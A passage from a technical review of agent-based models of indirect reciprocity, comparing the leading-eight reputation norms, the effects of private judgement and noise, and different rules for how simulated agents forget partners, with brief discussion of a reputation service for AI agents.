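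The rules also differ in what happens when a discriminator means to help but fails. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) explains that under image scoring the discriminator becomes bad, the next donor refuses to help it and becomes bad as well, and the refusals can spread until cooperation collapses. Under simple standing, the next donor's refusal counts as justified, so the chain stops there.

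### The leading eight

An observer can also consider the donor's previous reputation, which makes the rule third-order. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa combined all 256 third-order judging rules with the 16 possible ways of acting on two good-or-bad labels. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable, meaning a few agents behaving differently would earn less than the rest and so could not spread. Researchers call these the leading eight, or L1 to L8.

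Fujimoto and Ohtsuki set out four features that all eight rules share. A good agent that helps a good one stays good. Any agent that refuses a good one becomes bad. A good agent refuses a bad one and stays good. A bad agent can become good again by helping a good one. Image scoring lacks the third feature. The remaining three verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one |
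|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad |

When two bad agents meet, the donor helps under L1 and L2 and refuses under the other six.

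These results assume that labels are public, meaning one observer judges each act and everybody adopts the verdict. Mistaken verdicts do limited harm because all agents share them. If the observer gets the label wrong with probability μ, an agent gets a good label with probability 1 − μ by helping and μ by refusing, so helping raises the chance by 1 − 2μ. Since a good label is worth b when everyone knows it, an agent gains by helping only if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, that holds for error rates below 40%, although near that limit agents would often refuse one another.

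Researchers have recently worked out much of the theory for public labels. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derive the conditions for every stable rule by comparing the long-run payoffs of keeping and losing a good reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents that learn from their payoffs can sustain all of the leading eight if the weight they put on future payoffs exceeds c/b.

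The broadest search so far is by Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. They let observers also consider what the recipient did, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and tested these in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In a snowdrift game, the best reply to a partner that defects is to cooperate, while in a stag hunt each player does best by matching the other.

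A group of 1,024 combinations stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. In each, good agents help good partners and refuse bad ones, and the judging rule is consistent, meaning an agent earns a good label exactly when it does what the shared strategy prescribes. L3 is not consistent, because its strategy prescribes refusing bad partners but a good agent that helps one keeps its good label. Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, though, so the finding matters mainly to modellers whose agents play other games.

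L2 is the only one of the eight that remains stable in all three kinds of game when errors are very rare. An L2 agent with a bad label cooperates with anyone it meets to regain a good one. With Axelrod's payoffs, two bad agents that both cooperate get 3 each, recover their good labels, and get 3 again in the next round, for a total of 6. An agent that defects instead gets 5 but stays bad, and then gets 0 when its next partner defects against it, for a total of 5.

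Some of the 1,024 combinations work the opposite way, and an agent with a bad reputation regains a good one by refusing to cooperate with anyone it meets. Peña and colleagues liken this to honour cultures, in which people restore their standing by retaliating. This arrangement is stable in snowdrift games and stag hunts but not in every prisoner's dilemma.

### When agents disagree

In many simulations agents see different events and receive no public judgment of them, so each agent keeps its own label for every other. One agent's misperception can then distort other agents' labels. Suppose agent A mistakes C's help for a refusal and marks C as bad. A later refuses C, believing this is justified. B, which rates C as good, sees an unjustified refusal and marks A as bad. Then E, which missed all this, helps A. Under stern judging, B marks E as bad too, for helping a bad agent. B has now wrongly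 marked two agents as bad, although it never misperceived anything.

How far a disagreement spreads depends on the rule. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient reach opposite verdicts on the donor whatever the donor does. Under simple standing, they reach opposite verdicts only if the donor refuses to help. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so, as *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes, reputations under this rule develop the same way whether agents judge publicly or privately.

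For stern judging, a short calculation shows where this leads. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a random agent, and e the chance that exactly one of them misperceives a given act. They disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient or if one of them misperceived the act, but not if both happened, because the two differences cancel. The chance of disagreement after a new act is therefore

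d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

While two observers disagree about fewer than half of the agents, further judgements increase their disagreement on average, until they agree only half the time, as they would by chance. If each observer misperceives 5% of acts, the chance that exactly one of them misperceives a given act is 9.5%. At that rate, observers who agree about everyone at the start disagree about more than 40% of agents after eight judgements per agent.

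Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated the leading eight under these conditions. Each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9, and each agent who learned of it misperceived it 5% of the time. When strategies were fixed, agents using L6 ended up with random opinions of everyone, and agents using L8 considered everyone bad. Agents using L3, L4, L5 and L6 rated unconditional defectors as good between 31% and 50% of the time. Under these four rules, a bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent becomes good, so defectors can gain good reputations by refusing to help one another.

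Hilbe and colleagues then let populations of 50 agents evolve, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each population had three available strategies: one of the eight rules, helping everyone and helping no one. L2 was used most, 89% of the time. L1 reached 30% and L7 24%, because both went through the same cycle as image scoring, in which unconditional helpers allowed defectors to spread. L3, L4, L5 and L6 stayed below 1%. L8 reached 50%, but its agents behaved like defectors and never helped anyone.

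L2 resisted defectors but did not produce full cooperation. Average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, and even in an all-L2 population it dropped below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. L2 agents always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors can occur before they do. Other simulations showed that agents whose rule differs from L2 in a single verdict may be able to invade.

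### Graded scores, tolerance and shared verdicts

An agent that remembers others only as good or bad can reverse its opinion of another after one act. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, kept the leading eight rules but let each agent score the others from −5 to +5. An act adds a point if the rule rates it as good and subtracts one if the rule rates it as bad, and an agent counts as good if its score is at least 0. An agent at +5 needs at least six bad verdicts to become bad, so an occasional misperception has little effect.

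With finer scores but otherwise the same evolutionary test, L1, L2 and L7 were in use more than 80% of the time, and L8 almost 70%. With L1, L2 and L7, cooperation stayed at around 85% even when observers misperceived 10% of acts. L3 to L6 still failed, because finer scores do not stop defectors from improving their scores by refusing to cooperate with one another. Schmid and colleagues therefore add to the four shared features the condition that a bad agent must not become good by refusing to cooperate with another bad agent.

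The four successful rules did best with an intermediate number of levels, because a long scale protects good agents from mistakes but also lets a defector keep its good reputation for longer. Moving from two labels to a three-point scale from −1 to +1 cut L2's share from 89% to 46%. Results hardly changed when Schmid and colleagues varied the threshold between −2 and +4.

Michel-Mata and colleagues keep the two labels, but their observers look at two of an agent's acts instead of one and call the agent good if at least one was good. They summarise this rule as "look twice, forgive once". Forgiving one bad act is essential because errors sometimes make well-meaning agents look bad. In their main example, agents fail to help 2% of the time and observers misjudge 2% of acts, so an agent that always means to help a good partner looks bad in about 3.9% of its acts. An observer that required two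 good acts would call this agent bad 7.7% of the time, about twice as often as after a single look. An observer that forgives one bad act would do so about 0.15% of the time.

With b/c = 5, a population using this rule cooperated in more than 99.8% of interactions under image scoring and under stern judging with private opinions. The rule also solves the scoring dilemma, because a discriminator can refuse to help a cheat without losing its good reputation. When agents could evolve to look at more acts without penalty, they generally evolved to look at two. But under stern judging, a few such agents cannot take over a population of defectors, so the outcome depends on how many there are at the start.

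Occasional generosity can help as well. Griffiths and Oren tested image scoring on the −5 to +5 scale and found that average payoffs rose when, in 1% to 5% of cases, agents helped a partner they would normally refuse. Giving an agent a better rating than it deserved also helped, but less. Schmid and colleagues, however, had earlier found that generous ratings reduced cooperation in a test with only good and bad labels.

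Agents can also avoid disagreement by sharing their verdicts, either through gossip or through a central authority that announces them. *Stern judging* fails when opinions are private but is among the most stable rules when labels are public, so sharing verdicts may be enough to make it work.

All of this assumes that agents judge as carefully as they can. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) models agents that differ in how carefully they judge. Once the population's error rate passes a threshold, careless judges earn higher payoffs than careful ones and the norm breaks down. If a simulation lets carefulness evolve, or lowers agents' payoffs for being careful, cooperation may therefore collapse under a rule that works well at a fixed error rate.

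### Do people use second-order information?

Laboratory evidence for the more elaborate rules is mixed. *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics* (González Silva, González Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 23 groups of seven people that Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed to distinguish image scoring from standing. They concluded that standing demands too much work and too much information about past interactions. In an experiment by Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram, people's decisions depended largely on how often the recipient had helped before, which is first-order information. Groups developed different norms about how often was enough.

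Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants never helped, some always did, and others followed higher-order strategies. A population in which everyone applies the same third-order rule is therefore a poor model of a human group. Michel-Mata and colleagues report that their tolerant rule still works when agents in the same population use different norms.

Xia and colleagues tried to build laboratory findings into a second-order model. In the experiment they draw on, people judged others by the fraction of their acts that were cooperative, with an extra weight of 0.165 on the latest one. Xia and colleagues keep the weight but apply it to verdicts on the acts instead of the acts themselves. Suppose an agent's last five acts were to help a cooperator, refuse a cooperator, help a defector, refuse a defector and help a cooperator. Its score is 0.83 under simple standing, 0.67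 under both image scoring and stern judging, and 0.50 under shunning. Image scoring and stern judging agree only by coincidence, since helping the defector counts as good under the first and refusing the defector counts as good under the second. The experiment supports the weighting, but not the assumption that people first sort refusals into justified and unjustified ones.

### Matching the rule to what agents can see

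If agents see what others do but know nothing about the recipients, they can only use a first-order rule. Image scoring works reasonably well if agents look at two or more of a partner's acts and forgive one, or keep a graded score. The chance of knowing a partner's score must exceed c/b. This condition is harder to meet in larger groups unless the number of onlookers grows too.

If the program gives every agent one public label, L2 is the safest of the leading eight. Stern judging is simpler, because the observer can ignore the donor's own label, and it works just as well in the donation game. It does worse when agents form their own opinions, so a model that starts with public labels and later adds private ones should not keep stern judging without further changes.

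For private opinions, the results favour L1, L2 or L7 with graded scores on a scale of a few points either side of zero. Good-or-bad labels are adequate only if errors are very rare or observers look at more than one act, and L3 to L6 do badly with either kind of score. At an error rate of 2%, cooperation was nearly full when observers looked at two acts and forgave one bad one. L2 with good-or-bad labels fell to about 70% cooperation at a 5% error rate, while graded scores gave around 85% at 10%. These simulations used b = 5 and c = 1, so a modeller whose agents gain less from being helped should repeat the test with their own payoffs, including both agents that help everyone and agents that help no one.

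## Setting how fast agents forget

A judging rule determines what an agent writes into its record of another, and a forgetting rule determines how long the entry counts. In published models, some records lose half their strength in about seven steps, while others take more than a thousand. In some models, an agent that meets nobody never forgets anything. The modeler must also choose how an agent treats a partner after losing a memory of it, because models that forget equally fast can reach very different levels of cooperation depending on this choice.

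### Four ways to lose a memory

The retention factor described earlier shrinks every score at each step. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025) uses a factor of 0.9 for network neighbours' opinions of one another. That gives a half-life of 6.6 steps, compared with 1,386 steps for friendships in Volkmer and Alsabah's model.

Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo (2018), in *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity*, erase records instead of shrinking them. Each agent keeps an entry for every other agent, which changes from false to true when that agent betrays it. At every step, each true entry has a fixed chance p of reverting to false. With p = 0.03, the half-life is ln 2 / p, or about 23 steps.

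Multiplying a score by 0.97 each step also gives a half-life of about 23 steps, but the two rules can produce different behaviour. Suppose a thief robs a hundred agents at once, each victim then rates it −0.9, and agents attack anyone they rate below −0.3. If scores shrink by 3% per step, all hundred victims stop attacking together after 37 steps. If each victim instead has a 3% chance per step of forgetting the theft, about half stop attacking within 23 steps, and about a third are still hostile after 37.

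Anyone who copies the erasure rule should check how the program draws its random numbers. Hižak and colleagues write that it picks a number from 1 to 100 and erases the entry if the number is less than the percentage p. If the numbers are whole and p is 3, only 1 and 2 erase the entry, so the chance is 2% and the half-life is 34 steps. Their main results use a half-life of 800 steps, which needs a chance of 0.087% per step. Whole numbers from 1 to 100 can't produce that chance, so the program must have drawn numbers in finer increments for those runs.

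In the third mechanism, time alone does nothing, and a memory suffers only from the encounters that follow it. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018), in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, took a forgetting curve from cognitive psychology. An agent correctly remembers an encounter with probability

p = L(k + 1)⁻ᵈ,

where k is the number of encounters it has had since, L is its accuracy when there have been none, and d sets how steeply accuracy falls. Their estimates for people are L = 0.87 and d = 0.22. An agent with these values remembers its latest encounter 87% of the time, one with a single encounter in between 75% of the time, and one with nine in between 52% of the time. The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens, so it has no fixed half-life. Accuracy halves after about 22 encounters, and halving it again takes more than 500.

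The fourth mechanism is eviction, in which an agent with a full memory deletes one partner to make room for another. If the agent chooses which partner to delete at random, eviction works like erasure, except that the rate of forgetting depends on how often the agent meets new partners. With room for 20 partners, each newcomer has a one in 20 chance of replacing any given old partner, so half the old partners are gone after about 14 newcomers.

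| Mechanism | What drives the loss | What the agent has left | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the score by 0.97 | Time | A weaker score | 23 steps |
| Erase with chance 0.03 per step | Time | The full record or nothing | 23 steps |
| Accuracy 0.87(k + 1)⁻⁰·²² | Encounters with anyone | The right memory or an error | 22 encounters, then over 500 |
| Random eviction, room for 20 | New partners | The full record or nothing | 14 new partners |

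The choice of clock matters when a modeller changes the size or density of the group. Under the first two rules, agents forget no faster in a crowd than when they are spread out. Under the other two, crowding makes agents forget faster, and two agents with no others around would hold their grudges forever.

### The level a relationship settles at

A retention factor means little until one knows how often the agents meet. Suppose B does A a kindness worth r every n steps, and A's score for B shrinks by the factor f at each step. Let S be the score just after a kindness. By the next one it has fallen to S × fⁿ, and the kindness then adds r. Once the relationship has settled, each gain exactly replaces the loss before it, so S = S × fⁿ + r, and

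S = r / (1 − fⁿ).

In Volkmer and Alsabah's model, r is 0.1, and f is 0.9995 for friendly scores and 0.9992 for hostile ones. A friendship score that keeps returning to a peak of 0.5 requires fⁿ = 0.8, or a friendly act every 446 steps, and it falls to 0.4 between acts. Keeping a hostile score at a peak of −0.5 requires an attack every 279 steps. If the acts instead come at random, once every n steps on average, the score fluctuates around r / (n(1 − f)), which is about 0.45 for the friendship.

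The distance from the final level shrinks by the factor fⁿ with each act, so a relationship can take a long time to settle. Two strangers who start at 0 and exchange one kind act every 446 steps reach 0.45 after ten acts, which takes most of a 5,000-step run. Teammates in Volkmer and Alsabah's model start at 0.75, so at that rate of contact their relationship would weaken even if they never quarrelled.

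If two agents meet once per half-life, fⁿ is 1/2 and S is 2r, so their whole history counts for at most two acts. With three meetings the limit is nearly five acts, and with ten it is about fifteen. A half-life of 6.6 steps is therefore not especially short if neighbours update their opinions at every step, while one of 1,386 steps may be short for agents that rarely meet.

A modeller can also solve the formula for f, which gives f = (1 − r/S)^(1/n). If friends meet about every 100 steps, each meeting adds 0.1 and a friendship should peak at 0.5, then f = 0.9978 and the half-life is 311 steps. This method bases f on something observable in the model, such as the average time between meetings.

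### What agents do once a memory is gone

The estimates of human forgetting that Stevens and colleagues used are based on an experiment in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011). The researchers showed 216 people the faces and names of simulated partners, told them whether each had cooperated, and paid them for recalling each partner's latest act. People made errors in 9.5% of trials with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Since a guess is right half the time, an error rate of 24% means people had forgotten in about half the trials. One intervening partner doubled the error rate, but meeting each partner more often made no difference.

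In the simulations that accompanied this experiment, when an agent's memory failed, it remembered the opposite of what its partner had done. Cooperation gave way to defection when this happened more than about 5% of the time, and real people make errors much more often than that. Taken at face value, this would mean human memory is too poor for tit-for-tat.

Stevens and colleagues tested this more carefully in later simulations. They placed 90 agents on a network, each with ten partners, and gave each of nine strategies to ten agents. Four strategies were versions of tit-for-tat. Another, grim trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. Agents played 100 rounds per generation with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament, and strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs for 250 generations. Stevens and colleagues repeated every condition 1,000 times.

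Without forgetting, cooperation reached 98%. With forgetting, it depended on how agents replaced the lost round. In one version, an agent substituted random moves for itself and its partner. In the other, it used the most recent round it still remembered. Averaged over all conditions, cooperation was 17% with random moves and 62% with the remembered round.

Skipping a lost round does little damage because most partners in this simulation are consistent. A partner who has always cooperated will also have cooperated in the round before the lost one. In Stevens and colleagues' supplementary materials (2018), guessing changed four to five times as many moves as skipping did. Guessing pushed agents towards defection, while skipping pushed them slightly towards cooperation. Skipping would work less well if partners changed their behaviour during their lives, because the older memory could then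 be badly out of date.

The difference is clearest with grim trigger, which cooperates only if it remembers both sides cooperating. Replacing a forgotten round with two random moves makes it defect three times out of four. Skipping the round can even help. If a partner defected by mistake and grim trigger forgets that round, it uses an earlier one in which both cooperated, and the two can resume cooperating.

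When two tit-for-tat agents play each other repeatedly, their long-run rate of cooperation depends on what they do when they forget, while how often they forget determines only how soon they reach that rate. Suppose each agent forgets the other's last move with probability m, and an agent that has forgotten cooperates with probability g. If each cooperates with probability x in one round, each cooperates with probability (1 − m)x + mg in the next, so x approaches g over time. Two agents that flip a coin when they forget therefore end up cooperating half the time, whether they forget half of their partner's moves or one in a hundred. Starting from cooperation, they still cooperate about 80% of the time after ten rounds if m = 0.05, but close to 50% after five rounds if m = 0.5.

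When people can't remember what a partner did, they may have a better fallback than choosing at random. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) had 83 people play a prisoner's dilemma with a changing group of up to five partners. Cooperation rose as the group grew. They fitted models of the players' decisions and concluded that group size had no direct effect. Instead, people with more partners to track were less sure what each had done, so they relied less on reciprocity and more on their general willingness to cooperate, which was fairly high. Players cooperated with 65% of newcomers. The partners were computer programs that the players took for people, so the experiment cannot show whether a whole group of forgetful people would prosper.

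A generous fallback makes an agent cooperate more with defectors as well as with cooperators. If an agent forgets half of its partners' moves and cooperates 65% of the time when it has forgotten, it cooperates with a steady cooperator 82% of the time and with a steady defector 32% of the time. If it flips a coin instead when it has forgotten, the figures are 75% and 25%.

Public labels raise a similar problem, and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* compares two ways they can fail. If observers miss some acts and the donor keeps its old label, neither the conditions for stable cooperation nor the level of cooperation changes. If donors and observers sometimes cannot look up a recipient's label, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost. Missed acts probably have no effect because they make a good label harder to earn but also make it last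 longer. If observers see only a fraction q of acts, helping earns a good label with probability q, but the label then lasts for 1/q turns on average, and the two effects cancel. When nobody can look up a label, its owner gains nothing from it at that meeting, and nothing later makes up for the loss.

### Uneven contact protects memory

Stevens and colleagues also varied how agents divided their 100 rounds among ten partners. In one condition, agents played ten rounds with each partner. In another, modelled on how people distribute their social contacts, they played 33 rounds with one partner, 23 with the next, 15 with the third, and so on down to one round with each of the last two. In this second condition, an agent had on average only about two other encounters between meetings with its most frequent partner, instead of nine. By the formula above, it remembered about 68% of those meetings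 correctly instead of 52%.

Uneven contact reduced the damage from forgetting in nearly all conditions. With L = 1, d = 0.25 and guessing, forgetting cut cooperation by 85% when contact was even and by 71% when it was highly uneven, a difference of 14 points. The difference was 7 points with the values estimated for people, and 53 points when agents skipped lost rounds. The benefit of uneven contact held with a higher payoff for mutual cooperation and with two other methods of choosing which agents reproduce.

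Ten partners is a small social circle, so Stevens and colleagues also inserted extra encounters that had no payoff and only pushed older memories back. With 1,500 encounters per agent, equivalent to 150 partners, cooperation stayed high if contact was highly uneven and agents skipped, but fell steeply if contact was even.

Pairing agents at random, as many models do, is therefore a harsh test of memory, and it may cause part of the collapse in those models. In Volkmer and Alsabah's model, agents choose whom they interact with and settle into pairs that talk constantly, so contact is very uneven.

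### Whom to forget when memory is full

Unlike the other mechanisms, eviction requires a choice of whom to forget. Çetin and Bingol (2014), in *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, compared five rules for making that choice. They simulated 100 agents that either always cooperated or always defected, and refused to play with anyone they remembered as a defector. Depending on the rule, an agent with a full memory forgot only cooperators, only defectors, anyone at random, a cooperator or a defector depending on a coin flip, or a member of whichever type was more common.

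Their formulas show that memory works in such a model entirely by reducing what defectors score. In a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors where each pair meets five times on average, an average cooperator scores 750 points without memory and an average defector scores 1,500. If everyone remembers everyone, a cooperator still scores 750, because being exploited and refusing to play both give 0 points. A defector's score falls to about 299, since it can exploit each cooperator only once.

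An agent therefore benefits most from remembering defectors. Of the five rules, forgetting only cooperators worked best and forgetting only defectors worked worst. An agent loses nothing by forgetting a cooperator, because it plays with strangers anyway, but if it forgets a defector, it can be exploited again before it relearns the defector's type. Forgetting the more common type saves memory for the less common one, but it leaves agents defenceless when most of the population are defectors. For every share of defectors there was a minimum memory size above which cooperators earned more than defectors, and this minimum fell when pairs met more often.

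This result needs qualifying when agents make mistakes. Cinar and Bingol simulated a population split evenly between cooperators that defected 10% of the time and defectors that cooperated 10% of the time. When agents relied only on their own memory, forgetting cooperators first was still the best rule. Under that rule, cooperators earned more than average once they could remember 30% of the population. They had to remember more than 50% if they forgot at random or forgot defectors first.

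Görkem and Bingol found that the rule has a serious side effect. It seldom deletes agents that look like defectors, so a cooperator blacklisted after one accidental defection tends to stay blacklisted. In a run where each cooperator could remember 20 others, it remembered an average of 19.3 as defectors, but only 13.1 of the agents in its memory actually were. Nearly all the rest were cooperators that had made a bad first impression. Cooperators earned 0.56 times the population's average payoff.

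They then made agents play at least three games with a partner before treating it as a defector, and the ratio rose to 1.13. Cases of a cooperator mistaking another for a defector fell from about 35,000 to 6,200. Agents that had not yet played three games formed a third category and were evicted more or less at random. Random forgetting also removes the bias, because it deletes false accusations as readily as true ones. Losing the true ones is a drawback, which is why forgetting cooperators remained the better rule when agents also waited a few games before judging a partner.

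Forgetting can help mainly because noise makes some bad records wrong, so losing one can correct an error as well as do harm. In Çetin and Bingol's model, every bad record is correct, so losing one can only do harm.

### When remembering costs something

In a simulation by Hižak and colleagues, half of the population always defected, and the other half played a forgetful tit-for-tat, defecting only against agents marked true in their lists. Agents wandered at random around a borderless plane and played a round whenever two of them met. Each could hold at most m true entries and lost k × m from its payoff at every encounter, whether or not it used the memory.

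Hižak and colleagues used k = 0.005 and a half-life of 800 steps for their main results. They measured how long the forgetful agents needed to catch up with the defectors' average payoff in groups of 40 to 140. For each group size, this time was shortest at an intermediate memory capacity. Agents with too little memory kept being exploited, and agents with too much lost more payoff by maintaining it than it saved them. The best capacity grew almost linearly with group size (r = 0.99), while the time needed at that capacity rose ever more steeply. They estimated that above about 160 agents, no amount of memory would let the cooperators overtake the defectors.

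They connect this to Robin Dunbar's finding that primates with a larger neocortex live in larger groups. Their straight line supports this less than it seems to, because half of every group were defectors. The number of agents worth remembering was therefore always half the group, and a capacity that grows in proportion follows almost directly. The limit of 160 lies beyond the largest group shown and depends on a single value of k and a single half-life. An agent that stores all 70 defectors in a group of 140 loses 0.35 at every encounter, and a lower k would presumably raise the limit. The agents also do not reproduce. When Hižak and colleagues let agents merge their lists when they met, those agents overtook the defectors up to forty times faster in large groups, although k was 0.008 in that case.

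Forgetting a defector does not improve an agent's protection in the model by Hižak and colleagues, even when its memory is full. Defectors in the model never die, leave or reform, so the agent can fill the freed place only by letting another defector exploit it. Hižak and colleagues suggest that forgetting helps when capacity is limited, because erasing old entries from a full list makes room for new ones. That would be true if defectors died, left or reformed.

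Memory can be a handicap even if the program deducts no points for it. In *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2016), agents inherited both their memory size and their probability of defecting. With the standard payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, memory shrank over the generations, and once it was small enough, defectors took over. Because no payoff was negative, refusing a game never raised an agent's score and sometimes meant missing points. Defectors that remembered other defectors missed the single point for mutual defection. Cooperators with long memories kept their misjudgements of other cooperators and became isolated.

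When Cetin and Bingol changed the payoffs so that an agent lost points whenever its partner defected, larger memories spread and protected cooperation, as long as the losses were not extreme. A modeller who wants agents to benefit from remembering their enemies should therefore first check whether enemies in the model can cause other agents losses.

A shorter memory can also produce more cooperation. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel model a prisoner's dilemma on a network and find that societies with very limited memory cooperate more than those with larger memory. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Mengel, Horvath and Kovářík (2010) limit the number of past periods an agent can remember and let altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators compete. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*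 reports a similar result in the laboratory. The experimenters prevented people from relying on their own memory and showed them a fixed number of past rounds instead. Cooperation was much higher with a minimal memory than with none, and highest with two rounds. Both results concern how far back an agent can look, while the minimum memory size that Çetin and Bingol found concerns how many partners it can keep track of, so they don't contradict each other.

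### Do injuries fade faster than kindnesses?

Volkmer and Alsabah let hostility fade faster than friendship because, they say, people forget negative events faster. They are referring to the fading affect bias, which Hoehne and Zimprich (2025) define in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes* as the tendency for feelings attached to people's bad memories of their own lives to weaken more and sooner, on average, than feelings attached to good ones. But participants in the *Time heals all wounds?* studies expected negative feelings to outlast positive ones, and expected negative feelings not to fade at all within a week.

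Recent studies suggest that people's memory for partners is flexible, according to *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Earlier studies supported some evolutionary theories that people should be especially good at remembering cheaters. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* reports that people remember whichever type of partner is unusual in their group, whether that is cheaters among honest people or the reverse. If that is right, people's memory resembles the rule of forgetting the more common type. In Çetin and Bingol's simulations, that rule did no better than forgetting cooperators, and did worse when defectors were in the majority.

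The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the fading affect bias is about how strongly a person still feels, while the cheater studies are about whether a person can recall who did what. Someone may stop being angry at a cheat and still refuse to lend him money. A single social score cannot represent this, because the anger and the information fade together. A modeller who needs both could store a feeling that fades quickly and a separate count of good and bad acts that fades slowly or not at all.

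The research also doesn't establish how much faster bad associations should fade than good ones. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents also remember places, with retention factors of 0.9995 for good associations and 0.9985 for bad ones. Volkmer and Alsabah give hostility towards another agent a half-life of 866 steps and a bad association with a place a half-life of 462, although they justify both with the same psychological finding.

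Agents become more forgiving when their memory of hostile acts fades faster than their memory of friendly ones. Suppose a program keeps friendly and hostile acts in separate scores, using Volkmer and Alsabah's retention factors, and agent B helps A once and attacks A once every 446 steps. The friendly score peaks at 0.50 and the hostile score at 0.33, so A comes to regard B as mildly friendly even though B attacks it as often as it helps.

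*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) models organisations that cooperate and compete at once, and it makes damage to a partner's reputation fade slowly. The damage is a number between 0 and 1, and trust in the partner can never exceed 1 minus the damage. Each violation adds 0.60 × severity × (1 − current damage), and the damage then fades by 3% per period. A violation of severity 1 against a clean record limits trust to 0.4. The limit rises to 0.7 after 23 periods without another violation, and to 0.78 after 33. Good behaviour prevents new damage but does not speed up the recovery.

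In a simulation of personal feelings, letting hostility fade faster than goodwill is a reasonable starting point. The case for doing so is weak when agents need to protect themselves from exploitation, because remembering defectors keeps cooperators ahead in most of the models above. Stevens and colleagues suggest that future models use separate forgetting rates for cooperation and defection. Until there are better measurements of these rates, a comparison run with equal rates will show how much of a result comes from the difference between them.

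### Fading scores in a running system

Designers of real reputation systems face the same choices. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate data sources, software tools and one another. For each rated item, Cairn keeps a pair (r, s) of good and bad evidence, as Jøsang and Ismail do, and both numbers have a half-life of three days. The published score is a weighted average of the corrected proportion and 0.5, with a weight of n / (n + 3) on the proportion, where n = r + s is the evidence that has not yet faded. So the score of an item that nobody has rated lately drifts back to 0.5.

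Whether that drift gives an agent a second chance depends on how others treat agents they know little about. Chard and colleagues simulated a mix of agents that always gave wrong answers and honest agents that rated them truthfully. When agents chose whom to consult at random, or in proportion to scores, the system identified nearly all the liars. Choosing in proportion to scores still sent some requests to low-rated agents, and those requests produced fresh ratings. When agents consulted only those with a score of at least 0.5 and enough recent evidence, detection collapsed, because nobody consulted the doubtful agents and so nobody rated them. Forgetting could not bring them back, because an agent whose record has faded lacks the recent evidence needed to be consulted.

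Cairn also illustrates an easy mistake in programming a simulation, which is to use a saved score without applying the fading since it was saved. Updating every record at every step is slow, so many programs store each score with the time of its last change and calculate the fading only when the score is needed. Cairn calculates the fading whenever someone reads a score, but saves the faded score only when a new rating arrives. A freshly calculated score therefore drifts smoothly, while the saved copy stays the same for days and then jumps.

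The jump can even go the wrong way. Suppose an item has r = 8 and s = 0, which gives a score of 0.79. After six days without ratings, r has faded to 2 and the true score is 0.60, but a saved copy still shows 0.79. If someone then gives the item a perfect rating, the program fades the old evidence, adds the new, and saves r = 3, so the saved score drops from 0.79 to 0.65.

In an agent-based model, a plotting routine might read the saved copy, or one agent might pass it to another as gossip. The charts would then show unfaded scores while agents acted on faded ones, and a relationship that had been weakening for a thousand steps would seem to collapse at the next friendly interaction. Saving the faded score without updating its timestamp causes the opposite error, because the next reading fades the score again for the same period. Chard and colleagues advise users to treat each score as an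 observation made at a particular time and to read it again before acting. Inside a simulation, the simplest safeguard is a single function that applies the fading and returns the score, with no other code allowed to access the stored number.

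## Letting remembered kindness guide the choice of partner

In most of the models so far, memory determines how an agent treats a partner it happens to meet, but it can also determine whom the agent seeks out. This particularly interests primatologists, because monkeys and apes spend up to a fifth of their time grooming one another, give most of that grooming to a few favourites, and often get groomed in return. Watching them doesn't reveal what they remember about one another, so several research groups have simulated macaques, a genus of Old World monkeys, to see how much memory such friendships require.

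One proposal, called emotional bookkeeping, is that an animal keeps a single feeling about each member of its group. Pleasant dealings strengthen this feeling, so the animal has to recognise individuals but needn't remember separate events. Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2014), in *The EMO-Model*, turned this idea into an agent-based model, and later used it to test how long the feeling must last and how much it must influence the choice of partner.

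### Liking and fear as two numbers

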